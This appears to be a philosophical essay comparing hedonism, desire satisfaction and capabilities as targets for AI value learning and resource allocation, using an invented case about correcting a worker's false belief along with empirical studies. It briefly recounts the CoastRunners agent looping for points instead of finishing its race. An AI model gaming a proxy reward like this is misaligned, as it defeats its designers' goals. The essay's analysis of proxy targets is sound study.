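# Which theory of well-being should value learning and resource allocation maximise?

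## The question, the three theories and the two kinds of procedure

A system meant to make people better off needs an account of what "better off" means. Its designers can specify one in advance, or the system can infer one from what people choose and say. Health services need such an account when they rank patients for treatment, governments when they decide who gets a housing subsidy, and builders of AI assistants when a user would enjoy one answer but benefit more from another.

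The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a person's well-being as what is ultimately good for her, as opposed to what is merely useful to her, such as money, or good for others. A donation to charity may be morally admirable and good for its recipients, but whether it is good for the donor is an open question.

Three accounts of well-being are the main candidates for a system of this kind. A person might be better off when she is happier, when the world is more as she wants it to be, or when she can do and be more. Someone can accept that one of these accounts is true and still deny that a procedure ought to maximise what it describes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications by itself. A person could, for example, hold a very élitist view of the good life but think that nobody may interfere with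 how others live.

### Hedonism, desire theories and objective lists

The usual classification comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), who sorted theories of what is best for a person into three families. He set it out in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to his book *Reasons and Persons*.

Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Jeremy Bentham, the classical utilitarian, thought the value of a pleasure depends mostly on how long it lasts and how intense it is. Parfit doubted that pleasures as different as quenching a thirst and knowing that one's child is happy share any distinctive feeling. He suggested that they are alike in that people want them while having them. In his example, Freud refused painkillers near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. On this version of hedonism,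 Freud had the better state of mind. On both versions, only what a person can notice in her own experience counts. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group, lists life satisfaction, meaning how a person rates her life as a whole, among the rival conceptions of happiness. But life satisfaction differs from how a person feels, since the parent of a newborn can rate her life very highly while feeling dreadful.

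Desire theorists hold that the best life for a person is the one that best fulfils her desires. A desire is fulfilled when the world is as she wants it, whether or not she feels fulfilled or ever finds out. Parfit pointed out that this counts too many desires. If you meet a sick stranger, hope he recovers and never hear of him again, the theory implies that his recovery would make your own life go better. Parfit thought that absurd, and preferred a version that counts only desires about one's own life, which he called the Success Theory. Desire theories became dominant partly because economists found pleasure hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed and money offers a common scale. This is a good reason to use preferences as a measure of well-being, but it isn't evidence that well-being consists in fulfilling them.

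Objective list theorists think some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and his examples of bad things include betrayal, deception and the loss of liberty. The lists can overlap heavily with what people want, but list theorists and Success Theorists disagree about which explains the other. A Success Theorist thinks deception is bad for a woman because she does not want to be deceived, whereas a list theorist thinks people do not want to be deceived because deception is bad for them.

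Parfit points out another difference, which matters a good deal for machines. The first two families of theory are purely descriptive. They judge how well a person is doing only by facts about what she feels or would prefer, so a system with enough data could in principle work it out. But no amount of such data yields an objective list, so somebody has to supply one.

### Where capabilities fit

Capabilities do not appear on Parfit's map under that name. The economist Amartya Sen proposed them in a lecture on a different question, what an egalitarian should want to equalise. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, was arguing against welfarism, which he defined as the view that the utilities in a state of affairs settle how good it is. Utility here means pleasure or the fulfilment of desire. (Many philosophers use "welfarism" more broadly, for the view that well-being is the only thing of value,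 whatever well-being turns out to be. A believer in objective lists can be a welfarist in that broad sense and cannot be one in Sen's.)

His argument uses the example of a disabled man who needs costly help to move about. If the man also gets less enjoyment than others from each extra pound, a utilitarian who wants the largest total of utility will give him less money than other people. John Rawls, the political philosopher, judged advantage by "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities and income, and by that standard the disability makes no difference. A rule that favours whoever has least utility does help the man if he is unhappy. But if he is cheerful enough that his total utility is as high as anyone's, the rule gives him no extra help, even though he still cannot get about.

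Sen concluded that if he still has a claim, it must rest on what he is able to do. Sen called the relevant abilities basic capabilities: moving about, meeting one's nutritional needs, having clothes and shelter, and taking part in the life of the community. The later, more general notion is the capability set, which contains all the combinations of activities and states that a person could really achieve. Like the items on an objective list, capabilities are things a person has regardless of how she feels. But capabilities are opportunities, whereas the items on a list are usually things a life actually contains.

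Sen does not say that we should maximise capabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* describes his aim as finding a space in which to judge the quality of life across cultures, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* notes that most readers treat the approach more as a flexible framework than as a precise theory of well-being. In the lecture, Sen denies that equality of basic capabilities is the sole guide to the moral good. He adds that an index of capabilities could be used to equalise, to favour the worst off, or to add up gains as a utilitarian would. He does not supply the index, and he says that any set of weights will depend partly on the conventions of a particular society. Anyone who wants to maximise capabilities therefore has to get both the weights and the instruction to maximise from elsewhere.

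### Theory, measure and target

A theory of well-being is a claim about what is good for people. A measure is an observable signal used as a proxy for well-being, such as a survey answer or a purchase. A target is the quantity a procedure is built to increase. Confusing them causes problems because even a true theory can make a bad target.

Suppose that hedonism is true, and that a company builds an app to make its users happier. The app cannot observe pleasure, so the engineers have users rate their mood from one to ten each evening and train the app to raise the average. Some changes that raise the average will really help users. But the average also goes up if the rating screen appears just after a football victory, or if the gloomiest users get so annoyed that they stop answering, and neither change makes anyone happier. The average rating is therefore a poor target even if hedonism is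 true, because the procedure can raise it without increasing pleasure.

Something similar has happened in a much simpler setting. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes how researchers trained an artificial agent to maximise its score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. The agent went in circles indefinitely, collecting points, and never finished the race. A high score is a reasonable sign that a human player is doing well, but it stopped being one when a strong enough optimiser pursued it. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, warns that maximising even a proxy that is almost right can be disastrous.

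Conversely, a philosopher might reject desire theories but still want a procedure to follow people's choices, because they think most people know their own lives better than any official does.

### Learning values and dividing resources

Value learning means inferring from behaviour, ratings or statements what a system should pursue on people's behalf. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers specify a numerical reward and an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes behaviour, assumes it is roughly optimal, and looks for a reward that would explain it. Many rewards explain the same behaviour equally well, a problem Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called degeneracy when they set out the method in 2000. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every behaviour is optimal under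 it.

Some of the ambiguity concerns beliefs. A woman who walks home every night may love walking, or she may wrongly think the buses have stopped running. To tell which is true, the system has to make assumptions about what she knows and how well she reasons. Gabriel notes that such assumptions about human rationality are controversial.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way of training language models. Raters compare a model's answers, engineers fit a reward model that predicts which answers the raters will prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Positive Alignment* that this mechanism does not favour any particular value system. The theory of well-being therefore enters, if at all, through the instructions to the raters. Asking them "Which answer do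 you like better?" can yield a different reward model from asking "Which answer would do this person more good?", even when they compare the same answers. A rater can only judge by what she believes when she rates, so she may prefer a false but flattering answer.

An allocation procedure decides who receives a limited resource. Whether it is a ministry's formula or a trained model, it has three parts: a score for each person, a rule for combining the scores, and a budget. In Sen's simplest case, people share a cake, and each gets more utility from a larger slice, but each extra crumb adds less than the one before. Sen gives no figures, so suppose the budget is 100 units and there are two people. One gets utility √*x* from a share *x*. The other, who is disabled, gets half as much utility from any given share, so a share *y* yields ½√*y*.

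If the rule is to maximise the sum of utility, the best division gives the first person 80 units and the second 20, because one more unit would then add the same utility for either person. If the rule is to make the worse-off person as well off as possible, the best division gives the first person 20 and the second 80. This leaves them with equal utility but lowers the sum from about 11.2 to 8.9. The theory of well-being and the scores are the same in both cases, so the change of rule alone moves 60 of the 100 units from the first person to the second. A dispute over who should get what may therefore have nothing to do with what well-being is.

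### What an AI system could be aligned with

Gabriel's paper contains an early and clear statement of the choice as it faces the designers of AI. Researchers had been speaking of aligning systems with human "intentions", "desires" and "values" as though these were much the same thing. He separated six possible goals, mostly for the case of one person and one artificial agent:

1. Instructions: the agent does what the person tells it to do. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and the agent may be just as literal.
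2. Expressed intentions: the agent does what she means. But she may be misinformed, or intend something harmful.
3. Revealed preferences: the agent does what her behaviour shows that she prefers. People choose things that hurt them, want to control or harm others, and learn to want less when they have had little.
4. Informed preferences: the agent does what she would want if she were rational and informed. That removes many errors, though a well-informed person can still want to harm herself or someone else.
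5. Interests or well-being: the agent does what is best for her, objectively speaking.
6. Values: the agent does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it.

Preference satisfaction covers the third and fourth items. Happiness is not listed separately and could only fall under the fifth. There, Gabriel mentions philosophers who reduce well-being to experience or desire, but he sides with broader accounts that include health, education, autonomy and social relationships.

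He finds capability-based measures attractive here for several reasons. Researchers can gather evidence about these goods, even if they cannot observe a person's interests directly. He thinks that disagreement about the core of well-being is fairly narrow, and that capability metrics have won some acceptance across cultures. A system that served people's real interests would not help them harm themselves, as one that followed their preferences might. In a group, it would also be less likely to harm other people.

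The argument from agreement is the weakest of these. Gabriel's source for acceptance across cultures is Martha Nussbaum, who is herself a leading advocate of the capability approach. People who agree that health and education both matter may still disagree about how much of one to give up for the other, which is Sen's indexing problem again. The argument from self-harm is better, but it supports something weaker than a target to maximise. Gabriel concludes only that not acting against human interests is a rough "boundary condition" on the acceptable use of AI.

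He does not stop at the fifth item either. Stealing may be in a person's interest, but that does not entitle her to steal. An account of interests also does not settle how to trade one person's interests off against another's, or whether future people and animals count. He therefore moves on to values, and then to how people who disagree about values could choose principles fairly.

Six years later the choice is still open. Laukkonen and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI systems that actively support human flourishing, but they decline to say which conception of flourishing is correct. They would let users and communities decide, because they fear that a system which treats well-being as a single objective to maximise will become paternalistic. That is a respectable position on who should choose, but whoever chooses still has to pick a conception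 of flourishing.

### Facts, beliefs, options and feelings

To compare the theories, this section uses *s* for the facts of a person's situation and *b* for her beliefs about them. Her options, meaning what she could really do or become, are part of *s*. Her feelings are separate from both *s* and *b*.

Happiness depends mainly on *b*, though a toothache hurts whatever one believes about it. If a fraudster empties a woman's savings account on Monday, the loss does not affect her mood until the bank's letter arrives on Thursday. Her prospects, meaning what her life is likely to hold from now on, depend on *s*, so they get worse on Monday. Beliefs affect prospects through action, since she will not apply for a grant she has never heard of.

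Parfit uses a case that separates the two variables. A man strongly wants other people not to deceive him, and believes that nobody does. In one version of his life he is right, and in the other he is wrong but never finds out. The two lives have the same *b* and differ only in *s*. For a hedonist they are equally good for him, since his experience is the same in both. For a Success Theorist the second is worse, because he does not have what he wants. A capability theorist would need to know whether the deception takes away any option he would otherwise have had.

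Preference satisfaction and capabilities both depend on *s*, but only preference satisfaction also depends on what the person wants. The theories differ most when *b* has changed and *s* has not yet had time to. On Thursday, for example, the woman opens the letter, feels far worse than she did on Tuesday, and can at last ring the bank.

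## When correcting a false belief makes a person less happy but better placed

The woman whose savings have gone feels worse once she opens the letter, but few people would say the bank was wrong to send it. Her false belief would have ended anyway when her card was declined. It is harder to say what is best for someone whose comfortable false belief would never have caused her any trouble she noticed.

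### Ana's case

In this invented example, Ana works in a hospital records office and believes that no better job is open to her. She is wrong, because a laboratory across town would hire her, and working there would qualify her for a third career. If nobody tells her, she stays in her job and rates her life 8 out of 10 every year for ten years, a total of 80.

Now suppose that an adviser, human or automated, tells her the truth. She applies and gets the post. The work is harder, but now that she knows about both jobs, she prefers the new one. She has three careers open to her instead of one. She rates her life 7 every year, for a total of 70. Her daily mood is a little lower than it would have been, because she comes home tired.

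| Standard | If nobody tells Ana | If the adviser tells her | Better by this standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affect | Slightly better mood | Slightly worse mood | Silence |
| Life satisfaction over ten years | 80 | 70 | Silence |
| Preferences revealed by choice | She keeps her old post | She takes the new one | Silence before she knows, telling afterwards |
| Informed preferences | She lacks the post she would want | She has it | Telling |
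| Capabilities | One career | Three careers | Telling |

Whether Ana's choices favour telling her the truth or staying silent depends on when the system observes them. Before the conversation, she goes to the records office every morning, and a system that treated this as proof of her preferences would conclude that she has what she wants. A month later, the same method gives the opposite answer, although her tastes haven't changed.

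The entry for capabilities depends on what "could really achieve" means. The laboratory would always have hired Ana, so if a career is open to her whenever she would get it by applying, three careers were already open to her, and telling her about the laboratory adds nothing to her capability set. The table instead counts her ignorance as a conversion factor, meaning a fact about her or her surroundings that limits what she can do with what is available. This seems the better reading, since a vacancy she has never heard of is no more use to her than one that does not exist. But a designer who measured capabilities by counting suitable vacancies would be using the first reading, and would record no gain from the adviser's help.

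### When the time horizon decides

A small change to the numbers reverses the conclusion about life satisfaction. Suppose Ana finds the new post miserable at first and rates her life 6 for two years, but then settles in and rates it 9 for the remaining eight. Her total is 12 + 72 = 84, which is more than the 80 she would have had in ignorance. Someone who wants to maximise Ana's life satisfaction over the ten years should now tell her the truth.

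A system with a short enough horizon should not favour telling Ana. Over *h* years, where *h* is at least 2, her ratings add up to 8*h* if nobody tells her and to 12 + 9(*h* − 2), or 9*h* − 6, if the adviser does. Both totals are 48 at six years, and telling her gives the higher total only over longer horizons. Discounting, which engineers commonly use to make a reinforcement-learning agent count later rewards for less than earlier ones, has a similar effect. If each year's rating counts for about 14 per cent less than the previous year's, telling her and staying silent give equal totals over the ten years, and with any steeper discount silence gives the higher total.

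Few companies track their users for six years. A company that trained an assistant on ratings from the first month, or even the first five years, would train it to leave Ana's false belief uncorrected, and might believe that it was maximising her happiness. That training target would be faulty whether or not hedonism is true. With the original numbers, though, Ana loses a point every year, so a longer horizon makes no difference and the theories disagree about whether to correct her.

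### The argument against happiness

The case for telling Ana can be turned into an argument against happiness as a target:

1. Telling Ana the truth makes her less happy.
2. Telling her the truth improves her prospects.
3. Telling her the truth is better for her.
4. So happiness is the wrong target.

The example stipulates that Ana becomes less happy, but the claim that her prospects improve needs more care. "Prospects" has to mean something that people on both sides can recognise, such as the work she can get and whether she would choose it knowing the facts. It can't mean the happiness she can expect, because the truth would make her prospects worse in that sense. A hedonist can agree that her prospects improve in the first sense, but will add that good work is valuable only as a means to happiness, and that it turned out to be a poor means in Ana's case.

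Whether real people resemble Ana is an empirical matter, and the evidence is patchier than the neatness of the example suggests.

### Does the truth make people less happy?

The closest experiment concerns pay. In March 2008 the *Sacramento Bee* newspaper put the salaries of California's public employees on a searchable website. In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2011) emailed a random selection of employees at three University of California campuses about the site, then surveyed everyone a few days later. The email raised the share who had used the site from 19 per cent to nearly 50 per cent, and most of the new users looked up colleagues in their own department.

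The main analysis covers 6,411 people. Among those who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, the email lowered an index of satisfaction with job and pay by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It also raised the share who said they were very likely to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, a fifth above the control group's share. There was no significant change among people who earned more than the median. These are averages over everyone who received the email, including those who never visited the site, so the effect on those who did visit was probably larger.

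An email about "pay inequality" might depress low-paid staff regardless of what they read next. To check for this, Card and colleagues sent some people at one campus a similar email about a site that listed only the salaries of top administrators. This placebo email had no significant effect on the low-paid. It also helps with the worry that missing answers produced the main result, since only about a fifth of employees answered the survey and those who had received an email were less likely to answer. The placebo email put people off answering about as much as the real one did, so it should have had the same effect if missing answers were the cause.

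Like Ana, the low-paid employees learned something true, became less satisfied and started to think about moving. But Ana learns about an opening, whereas they learned where they stood among their colleagues, and their rank mattered more to them than the size of the pay gap. Some of their dissatisfaction may therefore have come from the comparison. The survey also covered only their jobs, not their lives, and took place within days of the news.

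Larger-scale evidence comes from Norway, where tax records became easy to search online in 2001 and people could look up what their neighbours earned. Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, used surveys from 1985 to 2013 and found that the change widened the gap in happiness between richer and poorer people by 29 per cent, and the gap in life satisfaction by 21 per cent. The gap would also widen if richer people became happier, so these figures do not show that poorer people became less happy. They also do not show whether anyone used the information to get a better job.

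From 2014, Norwegians could find out who had looked up their records, which may have discouraged idle snooping. Perez-Truglia told the American Economic Association that transparency can take different forms, and that the task is to find ones that do less harm and keep the benefits. Similarly, an adviser who mentions the laboratory to Ana and then helps her through a hard first year may reduce her happiness much less than one who only sends her a link.

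Some evidence, however, suggests that people can feel better after learning bad news than if they remain uncertain. Huntington's disease is an inherited and fatal brain disorder, and a test can show whether someone is likely to develop it. In *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease*, Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues (1992) followed people for a year after such testing. At twelve months, both those who had learned that their risk was higher and those who had learned that it was lower were less depressed, and scored higher on well-being, than those whose estimated risk had not changed. People with no change in risk scored below their starting level of well-being at every follow-up.

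This result is good evidence against the idea that unwelcome truths always make people less happy in the long run. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if doctors gave the news to everyone at risk, because people who seek a test may be those best able to cope with the result. The scores also may not have measured happiness. The World Database of Happiness, an archive of research findings, excludes the study on the grounds that it used no valid measure of happiness.

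Another way to deny that the truth makes Ana less happy is to say that she was never really happy. The philosophers Steven Cahn and Christine Vitrano reject this move in *Happiness and Ignorance*, on the Blog of the APA (the American Philosophical Association). They tell a story, which they say is true, about "Eve", an assistant professor who loved her job. Her head of department praised her and kept assigning her to committees. She gladly took on the work and published only a couple of articles. When she came up for tenure in her sixth year, the head did not support her, and she lost her post.

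Richard Kraut holds that a person lives happily only if she is attaining the important things she values, or comes reasonably close. By that standard Eve was not happy, because she was not on course for tenure. Cahn and Vitrano reply that she plainly was happy, because her delight was real even though her beliefs were false, and her later misery could not change how she had felt.

They seem right about this, which means Ana's loss is real too. But it supports hedonism less than it might appear to. If Eve had understood her position, she might have looked for a job elsewhere, and she could have written more and sat on fewer committees. She was happy at Euclid, as they call the university, but badly placed there, and her happiness was one reason she did nothing about it.

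### Does the truth improve people's prospects?

Card and colleagues found few signs that disclosure had changed people's careers. They checked the campus directories again in August 2011, between 27 and 35 months after the emails. Among the lowest-paid quarter of each unit, people who had received the email were 2.3 percentage points more likely to have left, but the estimate is imprecise and the researchers call it suggestive at best. Those who left did not necessarily move to something better. Pay records for 2010 also showed no clear gain for the low-paid, though few people were getting raises in a severe recession.

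They also raise a possibility that closely matches Ana's case. A colleague's high salary is evidence about what you might earn yourself, so low-paid staff may have had more to look forward to after seeing the website, even though they reported less satisfaction. The experiment did not show this, but it could not rule it out.

Research on Huntington's disease offers clearer evidence of how mistaken beliefs shape people's plans. A child of someone with the disease has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting it, and since 1993 a blood test has been able to show for certain whether they have. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used data on 1,001 at-risk people in the United States and Canada who had not taken the test when they joined the study. Fewer than one in ten took it over about ten years.

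Many of the others were far too optimistic. Untested people in whom an examining clinician saw unmistakable signs of the disease put their own chance of carrying the gene at 52 per cent on average, and 11 per cent of them thought they had no chance. Their plans reflected this optimism. People who knew they carried the gene were more than twice as likely to have retired as people who knew they did not. Those who were unsure retired at the same rate as people who knew they were healthy, even when their symptoms made the disease at least 90 per cent likely. Some of them were presumably postponing leisure until years when they would be too ill to enjoy it.

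Oster and colleagues explain this with a three-stage model. First, a person decides whether to take the test. If she does not, she can choose what to believe about her health. Next, she enjoys or dreads the future she expects, and makes plans that fit her belief. Finally, the truth comes out and she has to live with those plans. Optimism leaves her better off as long as the pleasure of looking forward outweighs the harm of planning for the wrong future. Taking the test removes the option of being optimistic. The model also explains why people were more likely to take the test as their symptoms got worse, since planning as if healthy does more expected harm when the disease is more likely. On this account, avoiding the test may be the best choice rather than a mistake.

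The model is useful here because it assigns a value to both sides of Ana's dilemma. But it assumes that people choose the beliefs that are best for them, so it cannot provide independent evidence that those who avoided the test were better off. Some of the optimism may also be a symptom, since the disease can impair awareness, as the title of *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* indicates. Finally, each study covers half of Ana's case, in different people: Oster and colleagues measured beliefs and decisions but not happiness, while the result from Wiggins and colleagues concerns depression and well-being.

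Psychologists have long disputed whether learning the truth can damage both a person's happiness and their prospects. In articles published in 1988 and 1994, Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that most people think slightly too well of themselves, overrate their control over events and expect too much of the future. They said that people with these mild "positive illusions" are happier, kinder and more productive than realists. If they are right, an adviser who corrected people's beliefs would often leave them worse off by any of the standards in Ana's table.

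Badhwar (2008), in *Is Realism Really Bad for You?*, argues that the evidence that flattering illusions help people is weak. Surveys in which most people rate themselves above most others do not show that most people are deluded. If 60 per cent of a population each think they are happier than 60 per cent of it, 40 per cent can be right and only 20 per cent have to be wrong. Showing that illusions help also requires comparing people who have them with realists. For this comparison, Taylor and Brown had relied on studies in which depressed people seemed to see themselves more accurately, but by 1994 they acknowledged that depressed people may be biased against themselves. In that case, Badhwar says, the studies compare flattering illusions with unflattering ones rather than with realism.

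Van Leeuwen (2009), in *Self-Deception Won't Make You Happy*, suspects that being in a good mood leads people to think well of themselves, rather than the reverse. After all, plenty of people know that they are clever and successful and are still miserable. He also argues that people have to know what their options are to choose well among them, so false beliefs about options tend to leave them with less of what they want. This makes them dissatisfied and therefore less happy.

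Ana's case shows where that argument can fail. She misses out on work she would want, but she isn't dissatisfied, because she doesn't know she is missing anything. Van Leeuwen would call this "Matrix happiness", after the film, meaning good feelings without the good things that ought to go with them. He thinks such happiness seldom lasts, because reality tends to disrupt it. He also says that single examples cannot refute him, since he is asking what makes a good policy, not what might work once. That reply has some force for procedures, because a procedure is a policy. A system that left thousands of people with comfortable false beliefs would have many users like Eve, even if it also had a few like Ana.

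The dispute over positive illusions is less relevant to Ana, who underestimates her chances, than to Eve, who was too sure of tenure, or to people who discount the early signs of Huntington's. Taylor and Brown praised confidence and hope, and an adviser who tells Ana about the laboratory gives her grounds for both.

### Is the truth better for Ana?

A hedonist who accepts everything in the example will say that telling Ana harms her. Her mood is worse, and she is less satisfied with her life in each of the ten years. The hedonist can ask what she has gained from a more demanding job and two extra career options that she may never use.

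Critics of hedonism usually answer with cases like Parfit's deceived man, whose life seems to go worse without feeling any different. In one such case, a businessman dies content, wrongly believing that his wife loves him, his colleagues respect him and his firm is thriving. In another, a wife is happily married, unaware that her husband is unfaithful. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Shelly Kagan helped make such cases familiar. Badhwar describes a man who is confident that his unfaithful friends are loyal and his mediocre work is excellent. She thinks it makes sense to call him unhappy however fulfilled he feels, though by "happiness" she means a life that is worthwhile as well as enjoyable. Cahn and Vitrano would call him happy and mistaken, but this part of the disagreement is mostly about the word, which they use for a state of mind.

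Even if the deception made the businessman's life go badly for him, it does not follow that somebody should have told him. If his wife confessed at his deathbed, he would be miserable for an hour and could do nothing about it. There is a better argument for telling Ana, because she has ten years to use what she learns.

The main reason to think the truth is better for Ana is that she thinks so. She is the only person who has lived in both situations, and she prefers knowing. A hedonist can reply that people often want things that do them no good. He can also try to explain away our inclination to tell her. In ordinary life, comfortable mistakes tend to end the way Eve's did, so we may be imagining a later benefit that the example rules out. Or we may feel that Ana has a right to know and that it is insulting to manage her feelings for her. That would be a reason to tell her but would not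 show that telling her is good for her.

We can set aside the worry about insults by removing the adviser. Suppose the laboratory writes to Ana to offer her the post, and the letter gets lost in the mail. Nobody has deceived her or decided anything on her behalf. Most people would probably say the lost letter was bad luck for her, even if they knew what her ratings would have been. A consistent hedonist has to say it was good luck. That view is not absurd, but having to accept it is a considerable objection to hedonism.

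Ana's ratings may also overstate what she lost. She prefers her new life but rates it lower, perhaps because knowing what else is possible has made her standard stricter. If she rated her years in the records office today, she might give them a 5 instead of an 8. The 8 and the 7 would then be on different scales, and the difference between them would be a poor measure of her loss. This makes it easier for someone who cares about life satisfaction to favour telling her, but it doesn't help someone who cares about affect, because Ana really is more tired in the evenings.

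### From one case to a target

If the truth is better for Ana, then well-being is not the same thing as happiness, since the happier life was the worse one for her. Happiness may still be the right target, though. Suppose three of an adviser's hundred clients are like Ana. Maximising happiness would go wrong for those three, but maximising the number of careers open to clients might go wrong more often among the other ninety-seven. To reject happiness as a target, we need to know how often it fails, how badly, and what would replace it.

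The replacement cannot be a rule of correcting every false belief. Suppose a man believes he is healthy but has an illness that nobody can treat or slow down, and he will feel well for another five years. He has made his will, and no decision he faces depends on his health. Telling him would make him less happy and give him no new options. It is hard to find out whether he would want to know, because asking him would suggest that something is wrong. Only theories that count knowledge as good for people in itself, as some objective list theories do, give a clear reason to think the truth would benefit him.

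Badhwar firmly defends realism, but she accepts that ignorance is better when the truth can only crush a person and not knowing it does no harm. Her example is a parent who could learn the brutal details of an only child's death. She then supposes that the parent's habitual negligence was partly to blame. In that case, she says, knowing is better for the parent, but only if nothing else would break the habit and prevent another tragedy. On this view, a painful truth is worth having because of what the person can do with it. Huntington's disease falls between the cases of the sick man and Ana. There was no cure when Oster and colleagues wrote, but people who knew could still make better decisions about children and retirement, join research trials, and take a drug for the disease's effects on movement.

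In these cases the procedure only has to decide whether to leave a belief alone, but it could also change beliefs on purpose. Suppose women in some country cannot vote and are unhappy about it. The government could give them the vote, or it could run a campaign to persuade them that voting changes nothing, so that they stop minding. If the campaign works, it may make them just as happy while provoking much less political opposition. A procedure that maximises happiness would then choose the campaign. A procedure that satisfies whatever preferences people have would also choose it, because a woman who no longer wants the vote has no unmet preference for it. The campaign achieves nothing by the standard of capabilities, since the women still cannot vote.

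A preference theorist can answer that the women would still want the vote if nobody had misled them, and that their informed preferences are the ones to satisfy. This answer covers a campaign that works by spreading falsehoods, but it is less clear what the theorist should say about one that gets the women to care about other things without telling them anything false.

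## Subjective happiness as the target

Ana's case suggests that the happier life is not always the better one, but a procedure might still do more good by maximising happiness than anything else. Its designer would have to choose which quantity to maximise, because "happiness" can mean at least three.

### Affect, total affect and life satisfaction

Momentary affect is how good or bad a person feels at a given time. Total affect adds those feelings up over a day, a year or a life, so both intensity and duration count. The third quantity is life satisfaction, which researchers usually measure by asking people to rate how satisfied they are with their lives overall, from 0 to 10.

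Suppose Tomas could spend next year as a painter or an accountant, and we can score how he feels from −10 to 10, with 0 as neutral. As a painter he would be poor and galleries would keep rejecting him, so he would average 1. As an accountant he would average 3. At 16 waking hours a day, his total for the year would be 5,840 as a painter and 17,520 as an accountant. But he believes he ought to spend his life painting, so he would rate his life 8 as a painter and 5 as an accountant.

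A system that maximised total affect would steer Tomas into accountancy, while one that maximised life satisfaction would keep him painting. A system that relied on a single mood reading could do either, because he might report a 9 if surveyed at the opening of his only exhibition.

Designers have a practical reason to choose life satisfaction, whatever they believe about well-being, because it is quicker to measure than affect. The life satisfaction question takes about 30 seconds and fits at the end of any survey. In the Day Reconstruction Method, which measures affect in detail, people spend about 40 minutes dividing the previous day into episodes and scoring how each one felt.

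### Is life satisfaction a matter of desire?

Some philosophers argue that anyone who identifies well-being with life satisfaction has unknowingly adopted a desire theory. Parfit distinguished local desires, such as wanting lunch, from global desires, which concern one's life, or a part of it, as a whole. To say how his life is going overall, Tomas has to compare it with some idea of how he wants it to go. His rating therefore depends on how well his life matches his global desires, so a theory that counts only his rating seems equivalent to one that counts only his global desires. Both theories also appeal to people for the same reason, because they let Tomas decide what makes his life go well. Hedonism does not, since a hedonist thinks accountancy is better for him whatever he says.

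Life satisfaction and desire theories both come in two forms, one that depends only on a person's state of mind and one that also depends on the facts. This answers the obvious objection that satisfaction is in the mind, whereas a desire can be fulfilled or frustrated without anyone knowing. For example, a contented businessman whose wife and colleagues deceive him is satisfied with his life, but it is not the life he wants. Some desire theorists, however, count only whether a person believes she is getting what she wants. And the philosopher Wayne Sumner, who defends a life satisfaction theory, counts a person's satisfaction only if she would still be satisfied after learning the facts.

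This reply works for the theories if people judge their lives by what they want, though someone who rates her life by comparing it with her neighbours' may not be doing that. It works less well for targets, because a survey records what the businessman thinks. A procedure that maximised survey answers would leave him deceived, even if its designers agreed with Sumner.

Life satisfaction, unlike affect, also fails to account for the well-being of creatures that cannot judge their lives as a whole. A dog can be in agony, but it presumably has no view of how its life is going overall, and neither does a baby. If well-being consisted in such judgements, setting fire to the dog would not make it worse off. A defender could say that well-being is affect for dogs and life satisfaction for adult humans, but would then have to explain why feeling good stops mattering in itself once a creature can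 form an opinion about its life.

### The case for happiness

The case for targeting subjective happiness is strongest when happiness means affect. Suppose a prize committee votes to honour a reclusive chemist, loses the paperwork and never tells anyone. She had always wanted the prize, and in a sense she has won it, but it is hard to say what good it has done her. Hedonists can agree that prizes, friends and knowledge make lives better, but they say these things do so only through the experiences they bring, and that something that never affects a person's experience cannot benefit her.

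Pain is an even better example. When a nurse runs cold water over a burn, the patient benefits at once, and it would be odd to say that the pain was bad only because it lowered her opinion of her life. Hedonism takes it as a basic premise that pain is bad in itself, though other theories can also account for this.

Happiness also offers a common unit. A health service choosing between hip replacements and treatment for depression could compare how much better each makes people feel, and for how long. It would not need a committee to decide how to weigh being able to walk against having friends, which is the kind of weighting Sen left open. But adding up affect over time requires a real zero, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an extra year of life at a low level of affect adds to the total or subtracts from it. It also requires that pleasant and unpleasant feelings lie on one scale,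 which some researchers doubt because the two involve different brain systems.

A further argument is that people predict their own feelings poorly, so their choices may not lead to happiness even when they want it. Andreoni, Bernheim and Jia (2024), in *Do People Report Happiness Accurately?*, compared people's forecasts with the reports of others who had experienced the event. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who had recently been through a break-up reported being 1.44 points happier than people in relationships expected to be after a break-up. The gap was 2.23 points for the death of a loved one and close to zero for a promotion. If these gaps are real, a government that relied on the forecasts would spend too much on preventing setbacks from which people recover, and asking people afterwards how happy they are would correct the mistake.

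### The experience machine

The most famous objection to hedonism comes from *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974), which describes neuropsychologists who could give you any experience you wanted while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend. In a 1989 version, friendly aliens provide the machines, everyone else can use one too, and you forget having plugged in. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in and would be right to refuse.

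The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* warns against treating this as a proof, since the fact that most people value something does not show that it is valuable. The argument does better as an inference to the best explanation:

1. If hedonism is true, a life in the machine is better for you than an ordinary life, because it contains more pleasure.
2. Most people would refuse to plug in, even when they consider only their own good.
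3. The best explanation is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
4. So hedonism is probably false.

The same argument threatens life satisfaction theories that lack a condition like Sumner's, because the machine could also make you judge that your life was perfect.

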